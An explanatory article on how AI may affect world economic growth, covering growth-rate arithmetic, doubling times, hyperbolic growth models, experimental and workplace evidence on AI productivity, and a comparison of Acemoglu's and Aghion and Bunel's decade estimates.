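# AI and World Economic Growth: Incremental Productivity Gains and Explosive Growth

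## Growth rates, levels and doubling times

Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise economic output by helping people do more per hour or by taking over tasks, and it may also speed up research into new products and methods. Economists and AI researchers have made widely different estimates of how much this will add to world economic growth. At the low end, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, too little to detect in official statistics. At the high end, the world economy doubles every few years or faster, which has never happened before.

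Part of the disagreement is about what AI systems will be able to do, but much of it is about economics: how large a share of the economy a given improvement affects, how long firms take to adopt it, and whether extra output leads to still faster growth. The estimates are also hard to compare because they are in different units. One economist gives a productivity gain over ten years, another gives a change in the yearly growth rate, and an AI researcher may talk about the economy doubling. Converting between these takes a few definitions and simple arithmetic.

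### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. A loaf of bread is a final good, but the flour the baker bought to make it is not counted separately because the price of the loaf already covers it. Growth figures normally refer to real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for inflation. Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole world.

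Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes two equivalent ways to think about GWP. The first is to add up everything the world economy produces in a year, weighting each item by its value. The second is to multiply the world's population by average income. The two roughly agree because all the money people spend on goods and services becomes somebody's income. GWP can therefore double because twice as many people earn the same income, or because the same number of people earn twice as much. On the production side, factories can make twice as many phones, or the same number of phones with each worth twice as much. Historically, all of these changes have happened together.

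Estimates of AI's effect on growth are estimates of its effect on GDP, which measures production. Improvements in quality are harder to measure than increases in quantity, and Moll and Imas (2026) caution in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that GDP may not fully capture the ways AI makes people better off. Davidson points out that very fast growth would not necessarily be good for human welfare.

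Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when firms find better methods, but it also rises when they simply buy more machines for each worker. To separate the two, economists calculate total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not account for. Capital here means buildings, equipment, software and the like. In growth rates, the standard calculation is

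TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × growth in hours worked

where α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third in many countries. Suppose that in some year output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%. With α at one third, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and hours for about 0.7, which leaves TFP growth of about 1.3%. Labour productivity, meanwhile, grew by about 2%. The remaining 0.7 points come from the larger amount of capital behind each hour of work. Economists call this capital deepening, and it often follows a productivity gain, because better methods make new investment more profitable.

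An estimate of AI's effect on TFP will therefore usually be smaller than an estimate of its effect on GDP, even when both make the same assumptions about the technology. Comparing one economist's TFP figure with another's GDP figure will overstate how much they disagree.

### The current rate of world growth

In the latest official forecast, on 4 December 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 industrialised countries, projected world growth of 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). In October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, after growth of 3.5% in 2025, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). These rates are close to the average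 since 1900, which Davidson puts at about 3% a year. The examples below use 3% as the baseline.

Both organisations attribute some of the growth in 2026 to AI, mostly through investment in AI infrastructure and the related trade in hardware. That spending raises output while it lasts, whether or not AI later makes anyone more productive. It also raises output in the countries that make the equipment, which may not be the countries that buy it. The IMF expects the large import content of American AI investment to offset its boost to US growth, and it raised its forecasts for hardware suppliers such as South Korea and Malaysia. Imports don't reduce the boost to world output, because they are matched by other countries' exports.

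A world growth rate also depends on how statisticians weight the countries. The IMF weights them by the purchasing power of their incomes for its headline figure, but its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also includes a table using market exchange rates. Economies such as India's count for less at market rates, and because they tend to grow faster than rich ones, the world figure is usually a few tenths of a percentage point lower.

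The baseline growth forecast is a little uncertain. The OECD raised its forecast for 2026 from 2.9% in September to 3.2% in December. An AI effect of 0.07 percentage points a year, within the range of the lowest published estimates, is less than a quarter of that 0.3-point revision. It is smaller even than the gap between the OECD's forecast and the IMF's.

### Percent and percentage points

A growth rate is already a percentage, so people easily misreport changes in it. A rise from 3% to 3.3% is an increase of 0.3 percentage points, or 10% of the original rate. Someone who says "growth rose by 10%" may mean this, or may mean a rise of 10 percentage points, from 3% to 13%.

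Professional reporters can misstate changes in growth forecasts. According to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026), the OECD's December forecasts raised projected growth for 2027 "by three percentage points to 3%". That would mean the September forecast for 2027 was zero growth. *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026), in The Business Times, gives 3% as the September forecast and 3.3% as the new one, a rise of 0.3 percentage points.

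A less obvious slip appeared in coverage of an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people come to use it more widely and intensively. Xinhua reported the estimate in those terms, but The Business Times printed the range as "0.2 per cent to 0.6 per cent". A reader could take that to mean a one-time gain that raises output by at most 0.6%. An extra 0.6 points of output growth every year would leave output about 6% higher after ten years, which is ten times as much.

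Large multiples are also easy to misread. When Moll and Imas write that people might be 200% as rich in fifteen years, they mean twice as rich. "200% richer" would mean three times as rich.

### Doubling times

If output grows at a rate *g* each year, it is (1 + *g*) times as large after one year and (1 + *g*)^T times as large after T years. The doubling time is the T at which this multiple equals 2:

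(1 + *g*)^T = 2

Taking natural logarithms of both sides turns the power into a product, T × ln(1 + *g*) = ln 2, and so

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

At 3% annual growth, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.03, or 0.693 / 0.0296, which is 23.4 years. For low growth rates, dividing 70 by the rate in percent gives a good approximation. It becomes less accurate as rates rise. At 30% it gives 2.3 years, while the exact answer is 2.6.

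| Growth per year | Doubling time in years | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

The 30% row is the threshold Davidson chose for what he calls explosive growth, about ten times the recent rate. He illustrated it with past technologies. Electrifying factories and homes in Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950, and at ten times the speed it would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000 and needed ten hours of charging for half an hour of talk. By 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken about four years. The threshold applies to total growth, so some fields could move no faster than today (Davidson's example is fundamental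 physics) if others more than made up for it. New technologies would have to be adopted, not just invented, to count toward the threshold.

Describing a rise in growth from 3% to 30% a year as "ten times faster" is a slight simplification. The yearly rate rises tenfold, but the doubling time falls from 23.4 years to 2.6, a factor of about nine, because growth also compounds within the year, which matters more at high rates. This difference doesn't affect the argument, but it explains why figures from different authors do not always match exactly.

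The last row is even more extreme. An economy that doubles every year would be over a thousand times its original size after a decade. Moll and Imas quote one AI researcher who expects this rate of growth in the 2030s.

Most people have poor intuitions about what such rates imply, so Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be at some date, and then working out the growth rate. Being twice as rich in fifteen years sounds like a great deal, and it takes growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. Seen this way, growth of 4% or 5% a year is already very high, and a double-digit forecast implies that the world will be transformed.

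The required growth rates are higher if the acceleration comes later. If growth stays at 2% for the first five of those fifteen years, people would need growth of 6.1% a year over the remaining ten to end up twice as rich, and almost 25% a year to end up ten times as rich. Someone who expects AI to take several years to spread through the economy, and who also expects a tenfold gain by a fixed date, is implicitly forecasting close to explosive growth in the later years.

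### Ten years from a 3% baseline

Small additions to growth also compound into differences in output. The table starts world output at 100 and compares each case with a world that grows at 3% throughout.

| Case | Output after ten years | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 3% a year | 134.4 | |
| 0.07 points more each year | 135.3 | 0.7% higher |
| 0.2 points more | 137.0 | 2% higher |
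| 0.6 points more | 142.4 | 6% higher |
| 1 point more | 148.0 | 10% higher |
| 2 points more | 162.9 | 21% higher |
| Growth of 30% a year | 1,379 | about ten times as high |

The rows for 0.2 and 0.6 points correspond to the OECD's range for productivity growth, assuming that each extra point of productivity growth adds a point to output growth and that the gain lasts the full decade. For modest additions, multiplying the extra points by the number of years gives a good estimate of the gain in output. One extra point for ten years leaves output about 10% higher than it would otherwise be. This rule fails at the bottom of the table, where output grows almost fourteenfold.

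An extra percentage point of growth a year over ten years would make the world economy about 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. That is small compared with explosive growth, but very big by the standards of economic policy. Even an effect of 0.7% over ten years, though nearly invisible in any one year's data, permanently raises what the world can produce.

### Level effects and growth effects

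Everything so far describes output at the end of a period. It leaves open what happens next, and here the estimates differ in kind.

Suppose AI raises productivity by 10% once, with no further gains, in an economy that otherwise grows 3% a year. This is a level effect, meaning that output ends up 10% above the path it would have followed and then grows at its old rate. The size of the temporary rise in growth depends on how fast the gain arrives. If it is spread evenly over ten years, growth rises to about 4% for the decade and then returns to 3%. If firms adopt the technology within two years, growth rises to about 8% in each of those years before falling back. If the whole gain arrived in a single year, growth would be 13.3% that year and 3% the next.

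By the end of the tenth year, all three paths reach about 148, from a start of 100. A faster path does not turn a level effect into lasting growth, but it lets people enjoy the higher output for longer. Summed over the decade, the two-year path yields extra output worth about 113% of the starting year's production, while the ten-year path yields about 67%.

A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. If AI permanently raised growth from 3% to 4%, output would be 10% above the baseline after ten years, 21% above it after twenty and 62% above it after fifty, and the gap would keep widening. A level effect of 10% would leave output 10% above the baseline at all three dates.

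For the first decade, a permanent rise to 4% growth and a 10% gain spread over ten years produce practically the same data, so growth rates alone can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires evidence on whether the technology keeps improving, whether firms keep finding new uses for it, and whether it speeds up research.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Even a permanent growth effect leaves the economy on an exponential path, in which every doubling takes the same time. Some of the most striking claims about AI involve a different kind of path, in which a larger economy also grows faster. A simple equation for it is

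*g* = *g*₀ × (Y / Y₀)^*e*

Here Y is current output, Y₀ is initial output, *g*₀ is the initial growth rate, and *e* sets the strength of the feedback. If *e* is zero, the growth rate stays constant and output grows exponentially. If *e* is negative, the growth rate falls as the economy gets bigger. If *e* is positive, it rises, and output grows hyperbolically.

If the growth rate starts at 3% and *e* is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by the square root of 2, about 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before.

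| Doubling | Years it takes | Years since the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19.5 | 19.5 | 4.2% |
| Second | 13.8 | 33.3 | 6.0% |
| Third | 9.8 | 43.1 | 8.5% |
| Fourth | 6.9 | 50.0 | 12.0% |
| Fifth | 4.9 | 54.9 | 17.0% |

The first doubling takes less than the 23 years it would take at a steady 3% because the growth rate is rising. After 60 years output is a hundred times its starting level and the growth rate has reached 30%. The rates in this table are instantaneous, so they differ slightly from year-on-year rates.

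Because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Their lengths add up to 19.5 / (1 − 0.71), or about 67 years. The exact solution gives the same date:

Y = Y₀ × (1 − *e* × *g*₀ × *t*)^(−1/*e*)

The bracket reaches zero when *t* = 1 / (*e* × *g*₀), which is 66.7 years here, and output becomes infinite. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must have stopped describing the world by that date, but it cannot be used to work out how much earlier. The date is also very sensitive to the assumed feedback. It comes after 33 years if *e* is 1 and after 333 years if *e* is 0.1.

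Growth rises slowly at first in this example. After ten years the rate has gone from 3% to about 3.5%, and output is only 2.5% higher than it would have been under steady 3% growth. Data from that decade would look much like a moderate gain from a useful technology.

A high growth rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for growth to be self-reinforcing. An economy could grow at 13% for a year because a one-time gain arrived quickly. It could even grow at a steady 30%, which meets the threshold for explosive growth, with no tendency to accelerate. An economy growing at 3.5%, meanwhile, could already be on a hyperbolic path. To argue that AI will make growth accelerate, one has to show that *e* is above zero and stays there, for instance because extra output pays for more AI systems that raise output further. An observed rise in growth does not establish this, since it could come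 from a one-time gain.

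## What experiments and workplace data say about AI's productivity gains

Many estimates of AI's effect on growth start from how much faster people do a particular task with it. Some researchers report this as time saved and others as extra output per hour, and the two numbers differ greatly when the savings are large. If AI cuts the time for a task by a share *s*, someone who did that task all day could complete it 1 / (1 − *s*) times as often. Economists often take the natural logarithm of this multiple, shown in the third column below.

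| Time saved | Tasks per hour (before AI = 1) | Gain in logs |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.16 | 0.15 |
| 26% | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| 36% | 1.56 | 0.45 |
| 56% | 2.27 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.61 |

When gains are small, the percentage of time saved is close to the percentage increase in output per hour. The two differ widely at the bottom of the table, where going from a 56% to an 80% time saving more than doubles output per hour.

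### Early trials and METR's experiments

The first trials used short, self-contained tasks. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had college-educated professionals write documents such as press releases, and gave a random half ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work more highly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour. In both studies the less skilled workers gained the most.

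Most later studies have also found effects of 15% to 50%, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) note in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Most tested early generations of the technology, such as chatbots or autocomplete (software that suggests code as a programmer types).

The best-known contrary result comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

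METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks now took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, so these results alone don't show that AI made a difference.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people. Developers who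 ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to see how much this matters. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. These estimates fit METR's account of the bias. They also imply that the true speedup could be very large only if AI helped much more on the missing tasks than on the favourable tasks in the data.

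Developers report far bigger gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speedup of three times and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. A larger gain in speed than in value makes sense, because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey. METR suspects that they had in mind its earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. That finding is a good reason to discount the other answers too.

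### Time saved in Claude conversations

Experiments cover only a few occupations. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, covers many more because it uses 100,000 real conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. For each conversation, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work unaided and how many minutes the user had spent doing it with Claude. Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to a standard US list of occupational tasks and took the median of the estimates for each task.

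By these estimates, the average task would take about 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI, and Claude cuts the time by about 80%. The savings vary a lot. Compiling information from reports takes about 95% less time, but checking diagnostic images takes only 20% less, probably because experts already check them quickly.

Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates by giving it the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true durations, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. That is respectable, given that the developers knew the code and Claude did not. However, Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. The test covers only half of the calculation of time saved, because there was no comparable record of how long people take when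 they work with Claude.

Tamkin and McCrory weighted each task by its share of US wages. They assumed that tasks missing from their sample had no gain, that every firm would adopt AI within ten years, and that the models would not improve further. They estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points to TFP growth. Software developers account for 19% of the gain.

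Anthropic later lowered the estimate to about 1.0 point a year to account for Claude not completing every task reliably, according to the AI vendor Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*. The correction is nearly as large as the remaining estimate. Claude had been measuring the time people spent in conversations, and a conversation that ends with a wrong answer saves no time.

### Why field trials find a smaller gain per task

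An 80% time saving is a productivity gain of 1.6 in logs. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume a gain about a quarter as large for mid-2026, 0.30 to 0.45, based on field trials and on the firms furthest ahead with AI. McCrory is an author of both papers, so the difference isn't a disagreement between opposing groups of researchers.

Time spent working with the answer after the chat could help explain the gap. An 80% saving cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes. If the user then spends another 40 to 50 minutes checking, correcting and using the answer, the task takes about an hour, and the gain drops to roughly the range that Korinek and colleagues use. Claude has no data on what people do after they close the chat, and Anthropic lists this as a main reason its estimates may be too high.

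People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so a sample of conversations contains few cases where AI would have wasted their time. This selection raises Anthropic's estimate. Selection lowers METR's estimate, because its sample lacks the tasks that developers refused to risk doing by hand, which are the ones they would take straight to an AI model. A company's output per employee averages over all of the work, including the parts where nobody uses AI.

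Some of the gap may be out of date, since most of the trials tested older models. But Korinek and colleagues considered recent evidence when they set their range for 2026. In their most conservative scenario, the gain per task stays at 0.30 until 2030.

### From code to shipped software

Doing a task faster benefits the economy only if it leads to more or better products. Software is a good place to test this because developers leave a record of each stage of their work. They write lines of code and save related changes together as a "commit". They then open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. Eventually they publish a release, a packaged version for people to use.

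Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting code, and combined the public record with Microsoft's data on who used which tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because some non-adopters from the same year were probably using AI privately. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Interactive agents" write and edit code alongside the developer, and the last column adds autonomous agents, which work on a task alone.

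| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The gain shrinks at almost every stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, essential steps that AI has not sped up and that therefore limit the total gain. Someone still has to review the code, decide whether it is ready and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. With an elasticity of one, firms could replace a given percentage of one input with a similar percentage of the other. At 0.25 they mostly can't, so extra code waits for review.

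The headline figure of 180% is the sum of three effects (36%, 109% and 34%), which the researchers estimated on different groups of developers, some of whom adopted their tools in 2022 and others in 2025. It is also an average of individual percentage gains, which are largest for developers who were doing little to begin with. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%.

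The increase might have a cause other than AI, since people may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and found a short burst of activity but no lasting effect. Docker, a tool that packages software and may well be useful in itself, had a lasting effect of 23%, far below the 109% for interactive agents.

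The figure for releases is less reliable than the figure for commits. It covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted AI. It also differs a lot between tools, at 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for two others. If releases now contain more than they used to, counting them understates the gain. Counting lines of code can overstate it, because AI agents tend to write long-winded code.

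In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps after mid-2025 but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. A larger share of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. They may be worse, or users may take a while to find them. The data don't show which, and they leave out software that businesses sell to other businesses or write for themselves.

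### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use, and the researchers regard the results as an upper bound rather than a typical case.

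The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this was due to AI. He and colleagues also compared developers with others at the company in the same month, to remove anything that affected the whole company, and the figure fell to 1.46 times for developers with the level of AI use seen in April 2026. The average gain over all the months since each developer adopted AI ranges from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, mostly because the methods differ in how much of the company-wide surge in early 2026 they attribute to AI.

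The evidence suggests that the gain did not come from people inflating a closely watched number, for example by splitting one change into several pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But as the researchers acknowledge, none of their checks measures how much the extra code accomplishes, and they have no data on the company's sales.

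Code review came under strain because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company responded by giving much of the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but this coarse test would miss problems that make the code harder to maintain years later.

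A firm also has to subtract the cost of AI tools from whatever the extra output earns. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At 44 pull requests per developer per month, the April spending comes to about $19 per pull request, more than ten times the July figure.

### Steps without AI and hours without a new use

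Review is one example of a more general problem, which is that AI speeds up only part of most jobs. If AI did half of someone's work instantly, that person could at most double their output. Tamkin and McCrory give the example of a home inspector, who can write reports faster with AI but still has to drive to every house.

Workers can partly get around this by shifting their time. If coding becomes cheap, a researcher will run more experiments that need code, and the amount of code will grow by more than the researcher's useful output. METR (2026) worked out the relationship in July, after Anthropic's contributors had increased their code output about eightfold. The formulas are

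*U* = [β × *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

*U* is the increase in the researcher's overall output, *M* is the increase in code, *g* is the speedup per hour of coding, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. When σ approaches 1, the two formulas reduce to *U* = *M*^β. If coding used to take a third of a researcher's time, eight times as much code means 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much useful output. The increase is about 1.9 times if σ is 0.5 and still 2 times if σ is 2, so how easily one kind of work replaces another makes little difference. The result does depend on β, and on the assumptions that the new code is as useful as the old and that researchers divide their time sensibly.

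Time saved by AI may not increase output. In Anthropic's sample, users finished curriculum development work in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would otherwise take 4.5 hours. A teacher who saves those hours still teaches the same number of lessons. She may prepare better ones, help more pupils or go home earlier. These are benefits, but they don't necessarily raise the school's output as measured in GDP. In a business, the time saved raises earnings only if the firm uses it for more work that customers will pay for, or manages with fewer staff.

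Developers, at least, seem to have other work waiting. Some of METR's participants started a second task while an AI agent worked on the first. This raises their total output, but it also means a trial that times one task at a time will give a wrong estimate of the gain.

### Why later gains may be larger

All of these studies describe a technology that is changing quickly. For developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the tool's effect on commits was fairly steady through the summer and early autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released the Opus 4.5 model in November. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose tool ran on the same model throughout, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the rise came mainly from better models rather than practice.

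He and colleagues found that gains started at about 12% and grew as each developer used AI more. This looks like the effect of practice, but developers' heavy use coincided with the release of new models, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The cause matters for forecasts because if the gains come from practice, firms that adopt late will have to wait for them, whereas a better model helps everyone who already has the tool.

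More recent work by Epoch AI, a research institute, suggests that the largest gains are growing. Epoch had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce, unaided, each change to the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work. These AI estimates of human time have the same weaknesses as Anthropic's, and a company that builds coding agents is not a typical employer.

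Firms may also gain more once they organise their work around AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages, so the difference may not be due to age. Still, companies can replace old systems, and they can change who reviews what, as this one did within months. Tamkin and McCrory note that the largest gains from earlier technologies came from reorganising production rather than from doing the old tasks faster. Their estimate excludes gains from reorganisation, along with anything AI might add to scientific research.

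Developers with the full set of AI tools produce about 17 times as many lines of code as before but publish only 1.3 times as many releases. Better models would therefore add few releases if all they did was write code faster. Releases will increase further when AI can take over more of the reviewing and testing, or when firms decide they can safely do less of it.

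## From task savings to ten years of world output

AI's effect on GDP depends on how much of the economy is work that AI makes cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of customer support by 15%, a company that only does customer support gains a lot, but customer support is a small part of what a country produces. Most economists who estimate AI's contribution to growth over the next decade use Hulten's theorem to add up such savings across tasks.

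### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that when one activity becomes slightly more productive, aggregate productivity rises by the gain times the activity's share of the economy. With several activities, the gains add up:

TFP gain ≈ (share₁ × saving₁) + (share₂ × saving₂) + …

Each share is a share of GDP, and each saving is the proportion by which the activity's costs fall.

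Suppose a country produces $100 billion worth of goods and services a year, of which bookkeeping accounts for $5 billion. AI cuts the cost of that bookkeeping by 10%, which frees workers and equipment worth $0.5 billion. If market prices reflect what these resources can produce elsewhere, the resources will produce about $0.5 billion worth of other things. Output rises by 0.5%, which is bookkeeping's 5% share of output times the 10% saving. The calculation assumes that the former bookkeepers find work of similar value, whatever that work is.

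The theorem is exact only for very small gains. A large gain can change the shares, because a country may spend a smaller share of its income on bookkeeping once it becomes very cheap.

### Acemoglu's estimate

One of the lowest estimates comes from an MIT economist, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated as a draft in 2024. He multiplied four numbers for the United States:

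- **Exposure: 20%.** This is the share of tasks, weighted by their contribution to GDP, on which AI could save a significant amount of time. It comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues.
- **Profitability: 23%.** Many tasks that AI could do are not worth the cost of automating. Acemoglu took this share from a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, meaning software that interprets images.
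- **Labour savings: 27%.** This is the average result of two trials, one of professional writing and one of customer support.
- **Labour's share of costs: 53.5%.** AI saves labour, but tasks also need capital, so a 27% saving on labour is a saving of about 14% on the whole task.

By this calculation, firms will use AI on 20% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Multiplying this by the 14% saving gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

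Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, the right decision depends on context and there may be no clear record of success for AI to learn from. Allowing for this reduces his estimate to less than 0.53%.

GDP would rise by more than TFP because of capital deepening, an increase in capital per worker. Once capital has grown in proportion to output, the rise in output equals the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of two thirds, a TFP gain of 0.66% raises output by about 1%. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives Acemoglu's range for GDP as 0.9% to 1.6% after ten years. The top of that range requires more investment than this rule implies.

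### Mistaking ten-year totals for annual rates

Acemoglu's 0.66% is the total gain over ten years, but readers can easily mistake it for an extra 0.66 percentage points a year, which would leave productivity 6.8% higher after a decade. The economist Tyler Cowen warned about this in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), when the draft still had 0.71%, and added that he would find 0.71 points a year plausible. Acemoglu later lowered labour's share of costs from 57% to 53.5%, which accounts for the change from 0.71% to 0.66%.

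That is almost exactly what Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimated in *AI and Growth*. Using Acemoglu's formula, they found that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The inputs multiply to 0.0684, or 6.84% over ten years. Their printed formula then correctly multiplies by 10 to get the annual figure, because this combines multiplying by 100 to get a percentage with dividing by ten years.

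### How the same formula gives ten times as much

Changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Change | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Raise exposure from 20% to 60% | 1.99% | 0.20 |
| Also raise profitability from 23% to 50% | 4.33% | 0.43 |
| Also raise labour savings from 27% to 40% | 6.42% | 0.64 |
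| Also raise labour's share from 53.5% to 57% | 6.84% | 0.68 |

The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists the same inputs side by side. Aghion and Bunel's figures are 3.0 times Acemoglu's for exposure, 2.2 times for profitability, 1.5 times for labour savings and 1.07 times for labour share. Multiplied together, these differences make their result about ten times as large as his.

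The estimate of exposure to AI matters most. Acemoglu drew on researchers who assessed whether language models could significantly shorten individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who started from the abilities that jobs require and found that about 60% of work in the United States was exposed. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that this is not a share of GDP but assume the GDP share would be similar.

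Combining this broad measure with a 40% saving is harder to defend, because the saving comes from trials of programming, writing and customer support, which are among the tasks that suit AI best. If the saving were only half as large for the additional tasks in the broad measure, the gain would fall from 0.68 to about 0.46 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. Svanberg and colleagues found that 23% of the vision tasks they studied were worth automating at the prices of the time. Keeping that share for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel combined the Svanberg team's projections for falling costs with an estimate that computing costs had been falling by 22% a year. At that rate, about half of the tasks would be profitable to automate after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

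For the labour saving, Aghion and Bunel added a trial in which programmers worked 55.8% faster with AI. Acemoglu had left this trial out because the programming task was too narrowly defined. They also used a later result from the customer-support study, after agents had had a few months of practice. (The trials do not all measure the same thing, since some report time saved and one reports extra output per hour, but converting them would change the average only slightly.)

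Combining Acemoglu's narrow exposure with Aghion and Bunel's other inputs gives a gain of 2.3% over ten years, or 0.23 points a year. That is more than three times Acemoglu's estimate and a third of Aghion and Bunel's. Their full range is 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, but the ends require all the uncertain inputs to be low at once, or all high.

### Inputs from 2023 and a newer calculation

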